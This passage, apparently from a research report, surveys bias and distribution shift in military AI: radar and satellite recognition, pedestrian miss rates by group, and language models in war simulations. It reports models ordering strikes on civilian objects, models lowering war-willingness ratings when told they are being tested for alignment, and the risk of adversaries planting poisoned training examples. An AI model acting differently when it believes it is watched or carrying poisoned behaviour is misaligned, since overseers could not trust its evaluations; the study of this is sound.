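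The proof assumes, as Ensign and colleagues acknowledge, that patrols discover crime at its true rate and that every record is real. But a targeting system's records can include its own false positives. Suppose two districts contain no fighters and the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of the people it observes in each. If analysts enter those flags as confirmed sightings, this case is mathematically the same as the urn with equal crime rates. An accidental difference in the early records can then persist indefinitely, and one district can keep a reputation for enemy activity based entirely on errors. Discounting would even out the two districts, but it would not reveal that neither contains fighters. The urn also leaves out enemy movement away from surveillance, which might weaken the loop or simply make the records older and less accurate.

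### Limits on what anyone can prove about a new place

A developer with a good score on desert data would like a guarantee for the city. The best-known result of this kind is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a two-class detector h, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_T is the error in the new domain, called the "target" domain (not in the military sense), and ε_S is the error in the original domain.

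The term ½d measures how much the two domains differ. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of detectors the algorithm could have produced, between how often a pair disagrees over the desert and how often it disagrees over the city. The image models of D'Amour and colleagues give a sense of how large this gap can get. Their rate of disagreement rose from 25 to 51 per cent in unusual settings, although they had many classes and the theorem covers only two. Developers can approximate ½d without labels by training a classifier to tell desert images from city images. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger ½d.

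The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single detector available across both domains. If 4 per cent of the buildings in view have changed their use with no outward sign, any fixed detector is wrong about them either before or after the change, and λ is at least 4 points. Ben-David and colleagues state that if λ is large, training on the original domain alone cannot be expected to produce a good detector for the new one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as impossible to estimate, since that would require labels the developer lacks.

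With invented values of 2, 15 and 4 per cent, the bound guarantees an error of at most 21 per cent in the city, though the true error could be 3 per cent. The bound also applies to average error, so it does not separate false positives from false negatives or one group from another, and a low bound does not rule out any of the problems with averages described above.

Without labels from the new place, the training data may not be enough to determine how objects there should be classified. Suppose that no truck in the training data has a white tarpaulin, and that in the new city all such trucks belong either to the army or to relief agencies. The training data and the resulting detector are the same in both cases, so the detector cannot be right in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form of this argument and warns that making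 the training images and the new images statistically alike does not supply the missing labels.

Chen and Xia (2026) found in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the same gap undermines earlier bounds that include concept shift. Those bounds compare the correct labels for the same input in both domains, and the comparison can take any value for an input that never occurs in training. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input mainly with similar ones from the training data and compare the labels across each pair. Developers can estimate the resulting bound, which also covers noisy labels and more than two classes. However, they still need labelled examples from both domains, and the guarantee requires a detector whose output changes only gradually between similar inputs.

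A proof can establish what follows from given error rates and a given type of shift, but the rates and the type have to come from observation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating accuracy in a new domain is impossible without assumptions about the shift, and that no single method works for all shifts. On the road with the pickups, for example, the analyst sees the flagged share rise to about 3.1 per cent. This is consistent with either a surge of enemy vehicles or a detector that misreads a local pickup, and the analyst cannot tell which from more unlabelled video.

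Checking even a small sample of the flagged vehicles would expose the analyst's mistake, provided that somebody can establish what the vehicles really were. The analyst's theory predicts about 68 targets in every 100 flagged vehicles, but the true number is about 3. False negatives are much harder to measure. The detector missed 10 targets on that road among almost 97,000 vehicles it did not flag, or about one in every 9,700. Missed civilians are similarly hard to count, because the software has no entry to check for a person it never detected.

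## Laboratory experiments on image and radar recognition

Laboratory researchers work with images that are already labelled, so they can count the objects a detector misses as easily as the ones it flags by mistake. They can also change one condition, such as the year of a satellite photograph, and measure how much accuracy falls. Most public images are civilian, so results from them apply to weapons only by analogy. Radar is an exception, because there is a public set of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s.

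### How a radar classifier can rely on the ground

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. The picture shows how strongly each spot reflects the radar. It has no colour, and objects in it often have no clear outline. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. The grainy return from the ground around it is called clutter.

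The standard test for recognising vehicles in radar images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset collected by Sandia National Laboratory that shows fifteen targets from many directions. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes it as the most popular dataset in the field and also discusses its weaknesses. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), researchers usually train networks on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The best networks recognise more than 99 per cent of the test images.

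Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, doubted that these scores come from recognizing the vehicles. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect the radar return. The background differs between vehicle classes and is similar in the training and test images of each class. Earlier researchers had found that a network could beat random guessing on pieces of MSTAR images with no vehicle in them.

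To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained eight networks to recognise ten classes of vehicle. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter with faint noise, then restored them in every possible order and recorded how much each restoration changed the network's score for the correct class. The average change from restoring a region is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The table gives each region's share for four of the networks.

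| Network | Vehicle | Clutter | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 53.2% | 27.1% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 44.5% | 35.9% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 36.5% | 37.8% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.4% | 49.7% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Four of the eight networks relied more on the ground than on the vehicle, and the most accurate network relied on the ground the most. In the four classes where the vehicle stood out least from its background, A-ConvNet gave the correct class a higher score when noise covered the vehicle than when it did not.

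One clue was the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness. Each class had its own typical ratio, which was much the same in training and testing. Li and colleagues rescaled the brightness of the ground in each image so that the ratio varied at random within the same narrow band for every class. The networks then relied less on the ground, which confirms that they had been using the ratio. The larger networks still used the texture of the ground, which rescaling does not change.

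Pretraining on ordinary photographs raised ConvNeXtTiny's test accuracy from 55 to 98 per cent and reduced its reliance on clutter, but that reliance was still the highest of the eight models. A developer who looked only at the test score would have concluded that pretraining had solved the problem. ConvNeXtTiny has about 28 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the result is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

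The standard test can't reveal this reliance on clutter, because its images contain the same misleading clue as the training images. A fielded classifier whose training images all came from one range could have the same fault, and it would then lose accuracy when the vehicles moved to other ground. The experiment did not test vehicles on new ground, so the size of that loss is unknown. The shares also depend on what replaces a missing region, so 50 per cent reliance on clutter does not mean that half the correct answers would become wrong in a desert.

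Introductions to AI often illustrate this problem with a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks, only to find that it had learned to recognize cloudy weather because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. In other versions, the network relied on the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects these versions and finds only secondary accounts that cite one another; no original experiment has been found. It traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. MSTAR is better evidence of this problem because its images and the code of Li and colleagues are public.

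### Training on simulated radar images

An army can rarely collect radar images of enemy vehicles from every angle, so developers often simulate them. In 2019, the United States Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset for testing this approach, called SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). It contains 1,345 pairs of images across ten classes of vehicle. Each pair consists of a measured image and one simulated from a detailed model of the vehicle at the same viewing angles.

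Researchers train a network on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones. *IRASNet* (2024) describes two versions of this test. In the first, the simulated training images have viewing angles of 14 to 16 degrees and the measured test images have an angle of 17 degrees, so both the source and the angle change. In the second, both sets cover 14 to 17 degrees, so only the source changes and any fall in accuracy must come from the difference between simulation and measurement. The first version is less controlled but closer to actual use, in which several things change at once.

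The simulator treats the ground as a uniform rough surface, so the backgrounds in its images visibly differ from the measured ones in grain and reflectivity. This makes the test relevant to the fault in MSTAR. If every simulated vehicle stands on the same kind of surface, the network can't learn to tell a tank from a truck by the grass, but the background of any real image will be unlike those it was trained on.

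Good results on SAMPLE probably overstate what simulation can do in war. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) and the 2026 *Salsa* paper all object that the makers of SAMPLE used detailed knowledge of the measured vehicles to make the simulations match them as closely as possible. Enemy vehicles may differ considerably from the computer models, for instance because a crew might add armour or stow equipment on the outside. The 2022 paper adds that the makers shifted the measured images to centre each vehicle exactly as in the matching simulated image, which nobody could do in the field because there would be no matching image. The images also cover only 70 of the 360 degrees from which a radar might image a vehicle.

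The list of classes is a more serious limit on what SAMPLE can show about who gets misclassified. All ten are military vehicles, among them the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the M35 truck. SAMPLE can therefore measure how much accuracy a network loses by training on simulated images, and how often it confuses one military vehicle with another, but not how often it would mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a farm lorry, for a tank.

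Armed forces may well have better data than the public radar datasets. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) attributes the shortage of public datasets to the data being sensitive and hard to acquire. A classified collection could include many types of terrain and thousands of civilian vehicles, in which case the MSTAR results would exaggerate the problem. But it could also contain a misleading clue that its owners have not noticed and outside researchers cannot look for.

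### Satellite images across regions and years

Researchers can use civilian satellite data to test the effects of place and time on a much larger scale. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a task in which a network assigns each satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "educational institution". An armed force faces a similar task when it must tell a school from a barracks. The training set has 76,863 images from around the world, taken between 2002 and 2013. One test set covers the same years and another covers 2016 to 2018, and both use locations that do not appear in training.

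The network was a DenseNet-121, a standard design, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Its average accuracy fell from 59.7 per cent on the earlier images to 53.0 per cent on the later ones, including 48.1 per cent on images from 2017, the last year in the set. The loss of accuracy was very uneven.

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Change in points |
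|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |

Africa had the second-highest accuracy of the five regions on images from the training years, so a tester in 2013 would have had no reason to worry about it. Worst-region accuracy, the benchmark's headline measure, fell by 26 points, from 58.3 to 32.3 per cent. This understates Africa's loss of almost 37 points, because a different region had the lowest accuracy at the start.

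A shortage of African images can't fully explain the loss of accuracy there. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that Oceania has the fewest training images and Africa the second-fewest, yet Oceania lost far less. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. The African images also show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from elsewhere, so a shift in the mix of labels may explain part of the loss.

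To test how much newer training images would help, the researchers replaced half of the training set with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping its total size the same. Worst-region accuracy on the later images rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent, recovering 16 of the 26 percentage points lost. Average accuracy rose only from 53.0 to 57.4 per cent. The region whose accuracy had fallen most over time gained most from the newer data, but it remained well below the average.

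The problem persists in recent work. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same task with ten training methods on ResNet-50, which is also pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy on the later images ranged from 45.5 to 50.2 per cent, and worst-region accuracy from 27.0 to 31.5 per cent. The paper's own method raised the average by 3.5 points over ordinary training but the worst region by only 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The new training methods therefore left accuracy in the worst region low on this older network. The paper leaves foundation models, the very large networks trained on broad collections of images and text, to future work, so its results do not show how a larger pretrained model would perform.

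The African result is bias in the neutral sense, because it departs from equal accuracy everywhere. It does not yet show that the system puts Africans at greater risk, because overall accuracy counts all errors equally. Labelling a school as an army depot would count the same as labelling it as a shopping mall. A targeting study would need to identify which buildings the system mistakes for military ones and measure how often it does so in each region. It would also need smaller regions. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same images by country because conditions vary so much within each continent, so the figure of 32.3 per cent is an average that may conceal places with better and worse results.

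### Changes of viewpoint, season and sensor

Accuracy may fall in a new place partly because the task is harder there, not only because the place is unfamiliar. *WILDS* separates these two effects in a task that involves finding the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs. Detectors trained on images of European fields scored 77.1 per cent on other European images and 51.2 per cent on images from North America and Australia, an apparent loss of 26 points.

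The researchers then moved half of the North American and Australian images into the training set, in place of European ones, and tested on the other half. Detectors trained with those images scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for detectors trained without them and tested on the same images. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for about 14 points, roughly half of the apparent loss. The rest reflects fields that are difficult for any detector, including some where leaves hide the wheat heads. Similarly, if a vehicle detector scores well over a desert and badly over a city, unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop, because parked cars and walls would hide some vehicles even from a detector trained on images of that city.

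The loss also varied a great deal between sites. Without training on local fields, the detector scored 1.2 points lower on one set of photographs from Saskatoon in Canada and 31 points lower on one set from Maricopa in Arizona. Someone who tested it at a single new site could therefore conclude either that it transfers almost perfectly or that it hardly works.

Wheat changes with the season, so these images offer some evidence on seasonal shift. Four sets from Manhattan, Kansas, covered growth stages from just after flowering to ripening. The loss was between 20 and 24 points in all four, and *WILDS* infers that growth stage was not the main cause. The test covers only a narrow range of seasonal change, with no snow or bare trees. The benchmark also cannot show how much of the loss came from the camera, because cameras and wheat varieties changed along with the site.

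Wildlife cameras can test how well image recognition carries over to new viewpoints, because each camera has its own angle, lighting and background. Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to distinguish 182 animal species using images from 64 camera locations, then tested it at new locations. Accuracy was 42.3 per cent with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with their method. Macro F1, which gives every species equal weight however rare it is, rose only from 11.2 to 11.6 per cent, so nearly all the improvement must have been in common species. A military detector could likewise become more accurate overall while barely improving at recognising rare objects such as ambulances or aid convoys.

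The radar tests vary the viewpoint only slightly. The standard MSTAR test changes the downward angle by two degrees, and SAMPLE changes it by at most three. A drone that circles a vehicle or changes height produces far larger differences in viewpoint, so high scores on these tests do not show that a classifier would recognize vehicles across those differences.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

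The largest body of evidence on errors that affect people comes from research on self-driving cars. These studies test detectors on street photographs and usually report the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector fails to mark. In a system meant to find bystanders near a target, each miss would be a civilian the system failed to detect.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all of the 24 best detectors of the time missed children more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on four sets of photographs from European and American streets, to which they had added labels for age, sex and skin tone. On average the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector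 and dataset. The next table splits the average miss rates by time of day.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |

Detection was worse for every group in darkness, which also created a gap between women and men that hardly existed by day. Six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women at night. The gap between children and adults also appears to grow at night, from 22 to 25 points, but the main set of night photographs contains only 68 labelled children, so the three-point increase could easily be due to chance. The gap itself is far too large to be due to chance.

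The evidence on skin tone is much less consistent. The averages in *Bias Behind the Wheel* show almost no difference by day and no significant difference at night. The individual detectors that did show a significant overall difference missed lighter-skinned people more often. However, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites the same team as finding that older detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often, and it cites another study with a similar result. On average, the team's revised figures do not support the finding attributed to it. But those figures are based on only 789 labels for darker-skinned people, all from one American dataset, so they don't rule out a gap elsewhere.

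The remedy for the age gap depends on its cause. Children are less common than adults in street photographs, partly because they are in school for much of the day, so the detectors may have had too few examples. That would be training data bias, and more pictures of children would reduce it. But children are also smaller, and small figures are harder to detect whatever their age. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found that the pedestrians detectors missed tended to occupy small areas of the image, as children do. A sharper camera or a closer view would help with that more than additional pictures would.

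The gap between a detector's miss rates for adults and children is a poor guide to which detector is safest for children. The detector with the smallest gap, CSP, missed 38 per cent of adults and 50 per cent of children, a difference of 13 points. Faster R-CNN had a gap of 21 points but missed only 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. Faster R-CNN is more biased by a standard of equal treatment, but a commander trying to avoid harm to children should still prefer it because CSP missed almost twice as many of them.

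*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined how posture affects detection. It tested eight detectors, including three versions of the 2025 general-purpose model YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people seen from the side, people with straight arms, and people with their legs together, who are usually standing still. Hiding the lower body behind an object reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. In a war, people sheltering behind walls or rubble would often have their lower bodies hidden.

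Although it is an older design, Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between postures. Broader training may explain this, since its developers trained it on several large and varied datasets before specialising it for pedestrians. The comparison can't confirm that, because the detectors also differ in design.

When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0 to 0.75, Cascade R-CNN missed more people overall and put those who were partly hidden at a greater disadvantage. Its overall miss rate rose from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent, and the extra risk of being missed because of a hidden right knee rose from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points. For another detector, ALFNet, the same change raised the miss rate from 7 to 61 per cent. An operator who switched from Cascade R-CNN to ALFNet and kept the threshold at 0.75 could therefore see the miss rate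 rise by about 50 percentage points.

People who use wheelchairs, the group in Bruun and Bo's example, are hard to study because few images show them. *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (2022) describes users of mobility aids as highly underrepresented in common detection datasets, if they are present at all. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), which uses thermal cameras at road crossings, notes that an earlier set of 17,000 images came only from hospitals and other indoor spaces. *PMMA* (2026) supplies outdoor images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and tests seven detectors on them. It also notes that few datasets distinguish these people from other pedestrians. The shortage of images and the finding about hidden legs both make a higher miss rate likely, but neither measures how often a military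 detector would overlook someone in a wheelchair.

The most direct way to test for training data bias is to change who is in the training set. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex to study face detection. Detectors performed notably worse on the faces of Black people. When the researchers left one ethnic group at a time out of training, removing Black people widened the disparity more than removing any other group. However, detecting a face is a different task from detecting a whole person at a distance, and a drone's camera may not capture any faces.

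The pedestrian tests also leave out many of the people hardest to see. *Bias Behind the Wheel* used only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, because annotators could not reliably judge the age or sex of the others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues set the minimum at 60 pixels. The cameras were mounted on cars. From a high-flying drone, a person may be only a few pixels tall and visible mainly from above, so miss rates could be much higher and the gaps between groups larger or smaller.

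Neither study reports false positives by group. A pedestrian detector's false positives are things such as posts and shadows, which have no age or sex, whereas those of a system that looks for fighters include civilians. To test whether such errors are more common for one group, researchers would need images that identify people as fighters or civilians, which street photographs don't.

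## Experiments with general-purpose language models on military tasks

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Its developer then tunes it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A vision-language model also accepts images. The detectors in the laboratory tests each did one job, but one of these models can summarise a message, describe a photograph and propose a course of action. Armed forces already use them in targeting. For example, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's model Claude became part of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System in late 2024. However, Anthropic may no longer supply the American military, and other companies, including OpenAI, are to take over its role.

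### Why a commercial model is a case of context transfer

The developer of a commercial model chooses its data, tuning and tests for civilian customers. Standard tests measure factual recall, reasoning and coding, as Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, but military planning rarely has a single correct answer. An army that uses the model to work on target lists is therefore applying it to a task, and often to a population, that its developer did not plan for.

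Under UNIDIR's test, responsibility for a failure depends on the intended use, which has changed. When *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military use of their models. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have since removed their prohibitions and that each has contracts with the Pentagon. Once a company sells a model for military planning, planning is part of the intended context, and a gap in the data counts as training data bias, for which the company is responsible. The label "general-purpose" doesn't help determine who is responsible, because it doesn't specify a place, task or population.

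Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue against this transfer in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They say governments worried about AI helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglected the surveillance and targeting for which armies were already using it. They also argue that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data, so companies fine-tune commercial models on military data. However, the original data still shape the model and include personal information that could help an army or its enemy draw up target lists. No known method reliably prevents this.

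Their other main objection is that commercial models lack traceability, the documented history of every component that military and safety-critical systems normally require. Nobody can trace all the web pages in the models' training data or all the people who labelled examples and rated answers. An adversary could have planted misleading examples, and later tuning might not remove their effect. Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models.

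Most of this argument is about security rather than bias between groups. The paper acknowledges that the systems it cites for civilian deaths in Gaza are not foundation models, and that an exclusively military model would still be inaccurate. But traceability also matters for bias, because people need to examine data to find skew in it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, for example, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to label perceived gender and ethnicity across a large set of web images, and found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately with crime-related content. How often genders and concepts occurred together in the data predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in two image models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

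### The reply: broad training, military tuning and specific tests

The claim that networks cannot work outside their training distribution is too strong. The wheat detectors lost 31 points of accuracy at one new site but only about one point at another. Defenders of commercial models can also reply that broad training leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. The training data for a detector trained at a single test range may not include any market stalls, whereas a general model's data probably does. An army can then tune the general model on its own data and test it on its own task.

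*SAMChat* (2025) tested how well models could find military installations in aerial images that included 203 of them. A small open model with two billion parameters found about 97, while GPT-4 and Claude found 68 or fewer. Tuning roughly doubled the small model's detection rate without making it label more civilian images as military. This is good evidence for tuning, but it also supports the critics' preference for narrow systems, because the best model was a small specialist built on a general base. The commercial models tested, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

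Tuning need not ruin a model's other abilities either. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a model further on military doctrine, government documents and ten years of defence news. It did well on defence questions and remained competitive on general ones. But their test covers doctrine and news, so a good score does not show that the model would recognise a clinic in an old barracks.

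Task-specific tests reveal differences that general scores would hide. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and other American doctrine, and found that they varied substantially in how well they followed the rules. None of this establishes that tuning makes a model treat groups more equally. To test that, researchers have to change the group and hold everything else constant.

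### A general lean towards force

Discussions of "bias" in these models often mix up a lean towards force, different treatment of otherwise identical cases, and factual error. Only the second shows bias between groups. A model that recommends force too readily against everyone is dangerous, but it is not biased between groups. Nor is a model that gets facts wrong equally often for everyone.

The 2024 study *Escalation Risks* had language models act for countries in simulated crises. Most did little to calm the situation, even in neutral scenarios, though GPT-4 was an exception. The study suggests this may be because scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they back down. That would be training data bias, but the study did not test this explanation.

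Drinkall ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian objects as targets. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Tolerance for civilian casualties also rose as a crisis went on, from an average score of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An army's choice between two models could therefore affect civilians even if neither model discriminated against any group.

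In August 2026, Chupilkin ran a related test on stronger models (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 2026). The test asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average rating was 20.7. Adding a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values reduced the average to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models.

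The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. This was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian victims for 12 models with it. The change occurred mainly because the chance of success lost influence, and there was no clear general increase in the weight given to civilian harm. The experiment shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't test whether they discriminate, because the prompts named no country or group.

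### Changing only the country

The best-known test of unequal treatment comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios about unnamed states, replaced those states with real ones and asked each model to recommend an action. A follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and a stricter design.

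| | Foreign-policy benchmark (2025) | Nuclear benchmark (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 400 | 151 |
| Prompts after substitutions | 66,473 | 9,514 |
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B |
| Main difference by country | More force recommended to the US and UK than to China and Russia | Seven of eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea |

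In the 2025 test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the scenarios that offered only two choices. No model advised China, India or Russia to use force that often. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports the same pattern in an enlarged version of the test with an eighth model.

However, the cases sometimes differed between states. In one border dispute, the United States faces Mexico while China faces Russia, and advising more restraint against a nuclear power is not obviously bias. A re-run limited to scenarios that all five main states shared gave much the same results, but even a shared scenario can pair each state with a different opponent.

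More importantly for targeting, the benchmark compares the advice given to different states. A model that recommends force more readily to the United States than to China has not classified any nationality as more threatening. The people most at risk are on the other side of the dispute, and the researchers leave testing different opponents to future work.

The nuclear benchmark compares countries using otherwise identical prompts, so its differences by country are easier to interpret. But Jensen and colleagues accept that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate, and they cannot determine this with their design. The result for North Korea might also arise because a model reproduces what people have written about the country's behaviour instead of working out what the country should do.

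All five runs of a prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, although only the order of the options changed between runs. The country differences compare average answers, so a planner who asks once could get an answer that the model would not usually give.

The evidence that a conflict's location affects the models' responses is weaker. Drinkall set the simulated crises in three regions and found few significant differences. If the runs were evenly divided, each model had only ten per region, enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

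In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and found that refusals varied by region. The three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet states. The lack of post-Soviet refusals could be chance, since a model that refused scenarios at random at Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate of about 8 per cent would accept all 13 post-Soviet ones about a third of the time. The Arab-Israeli refusals are harder to attribute to chance, but the scenarios also differed in more than their region.

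### Changing the person or the language

Public studies of how language models assess individuals as threats are mostly civilian. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin. The caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and did not mention race in the other. Three of the five scenarios, including a stabbing and a street fight, showed no overall effect. Mentioning race made the response slightly more urgent for a drunk man outside a bar, but only in English. When a caller reported being followed home, mentioning race made the response less urgent in seven models in English and five in Mandarin. Averaging over all the scenarios would partly cancel these opposite effects. Because the comparison is with a suspect of unstated race, it also doesn't show how the models would treat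 a white suspect.

A model's bias can vary with language even when the content is the same. *WarBias* (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on stereotypes about displaced people and veterans. In Ukrainian, four of the six preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one group, most strongly about displaced people. In English translations of the same items, the scores were mostly balanced. The 2025 CSIS benchmark used only English, so it could have missed such a difference. Choosing between sentences is a very different task from judging whether someone is a fighter, but a model that reads local messages would also work in the local language.

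*WarBias* also found that further training on its paired sentences lowered the preference for stereotypes in 46 of 48 trials, when tested on claims that the training had not covered. In most of the Ukrainian trials, the training produced a preference in the opposite direction. Developers can evidently change this kind of bias, but they do not yet know how to avoid overcorrecting it.

### Vision-language models and the missing combatant test

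No published experiment appears to have tested how vision-language models sort people into combatants and civilians when only their sex, ethnicity or dress changes. The closest study is *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which used matched images of Black and white people in ambiguous situations. Race made no significant difference when four models chose between an innocent and a criminal reading of the images. But when asked to describe the images freely, one model, mPLUG-Owl, reported a nonexistent gun in images of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask.

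The model invented guns only for Black people, which is unequal treatment as well as a factual error. In a system that looks for armed men, this could produce false positives. The finding comes from a few scenarios and one early open model, so it is a reason to test current models rather than evidence about them. *VisBias* (2025) tested later models, with 11,200 descriptions from each. Gemini and Midjourney showed the strongest bias in their word choice, mostly towards Middle Eastern and Black people. The study did not measure whether the models reported weapons.

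### Factual and legal mistakes

Other failures occur because a model does not recognise what is in the scenario. In *WARBENCH*, compliance with legal constraints ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Models that identified more of the constraints also complied with more of them, which suggests that most violations began with a failure to identify the constraint. The small models frequently authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to a quarter of its normal numerical precision, as a unit with limited hardware might do, reduced its compliance to 7.5 per cent.

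Some caution is warranted with these scores because three of the nine models also served as judges, although they followed checklists written by military lawyers. The scores also pool all the constraints, so they do not show whether the mistakes affect one population more than others. Chupilkin's experiment included models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 but did not test whether they recognize protected sites.

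The quality of the tactical advice also depended on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. All nine models did best on wars between states, and Li, Wang and their co-authors suspect that the training data contain more about such wars than about insurgencies. Part of the drop may reflect harder problems, as it did for the wheat detectors. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to train a model on more material about insurgencies and repeat the test.

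### From a prompt to a working system

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the prompt. In a working system, such as those reported to have made translation and profiling errors in Israeli use, other software may assemble the prompt from sensor reports, messages and database records. An unbiased model would still give bad advice if a record wrongly described a school as a military site. An accurate record or a later check could also expose a biased answer before anyone acted on it. The experiments therefore cannot establish how often a model's bias would change who is attacked, and they may overstate or understate the danger.

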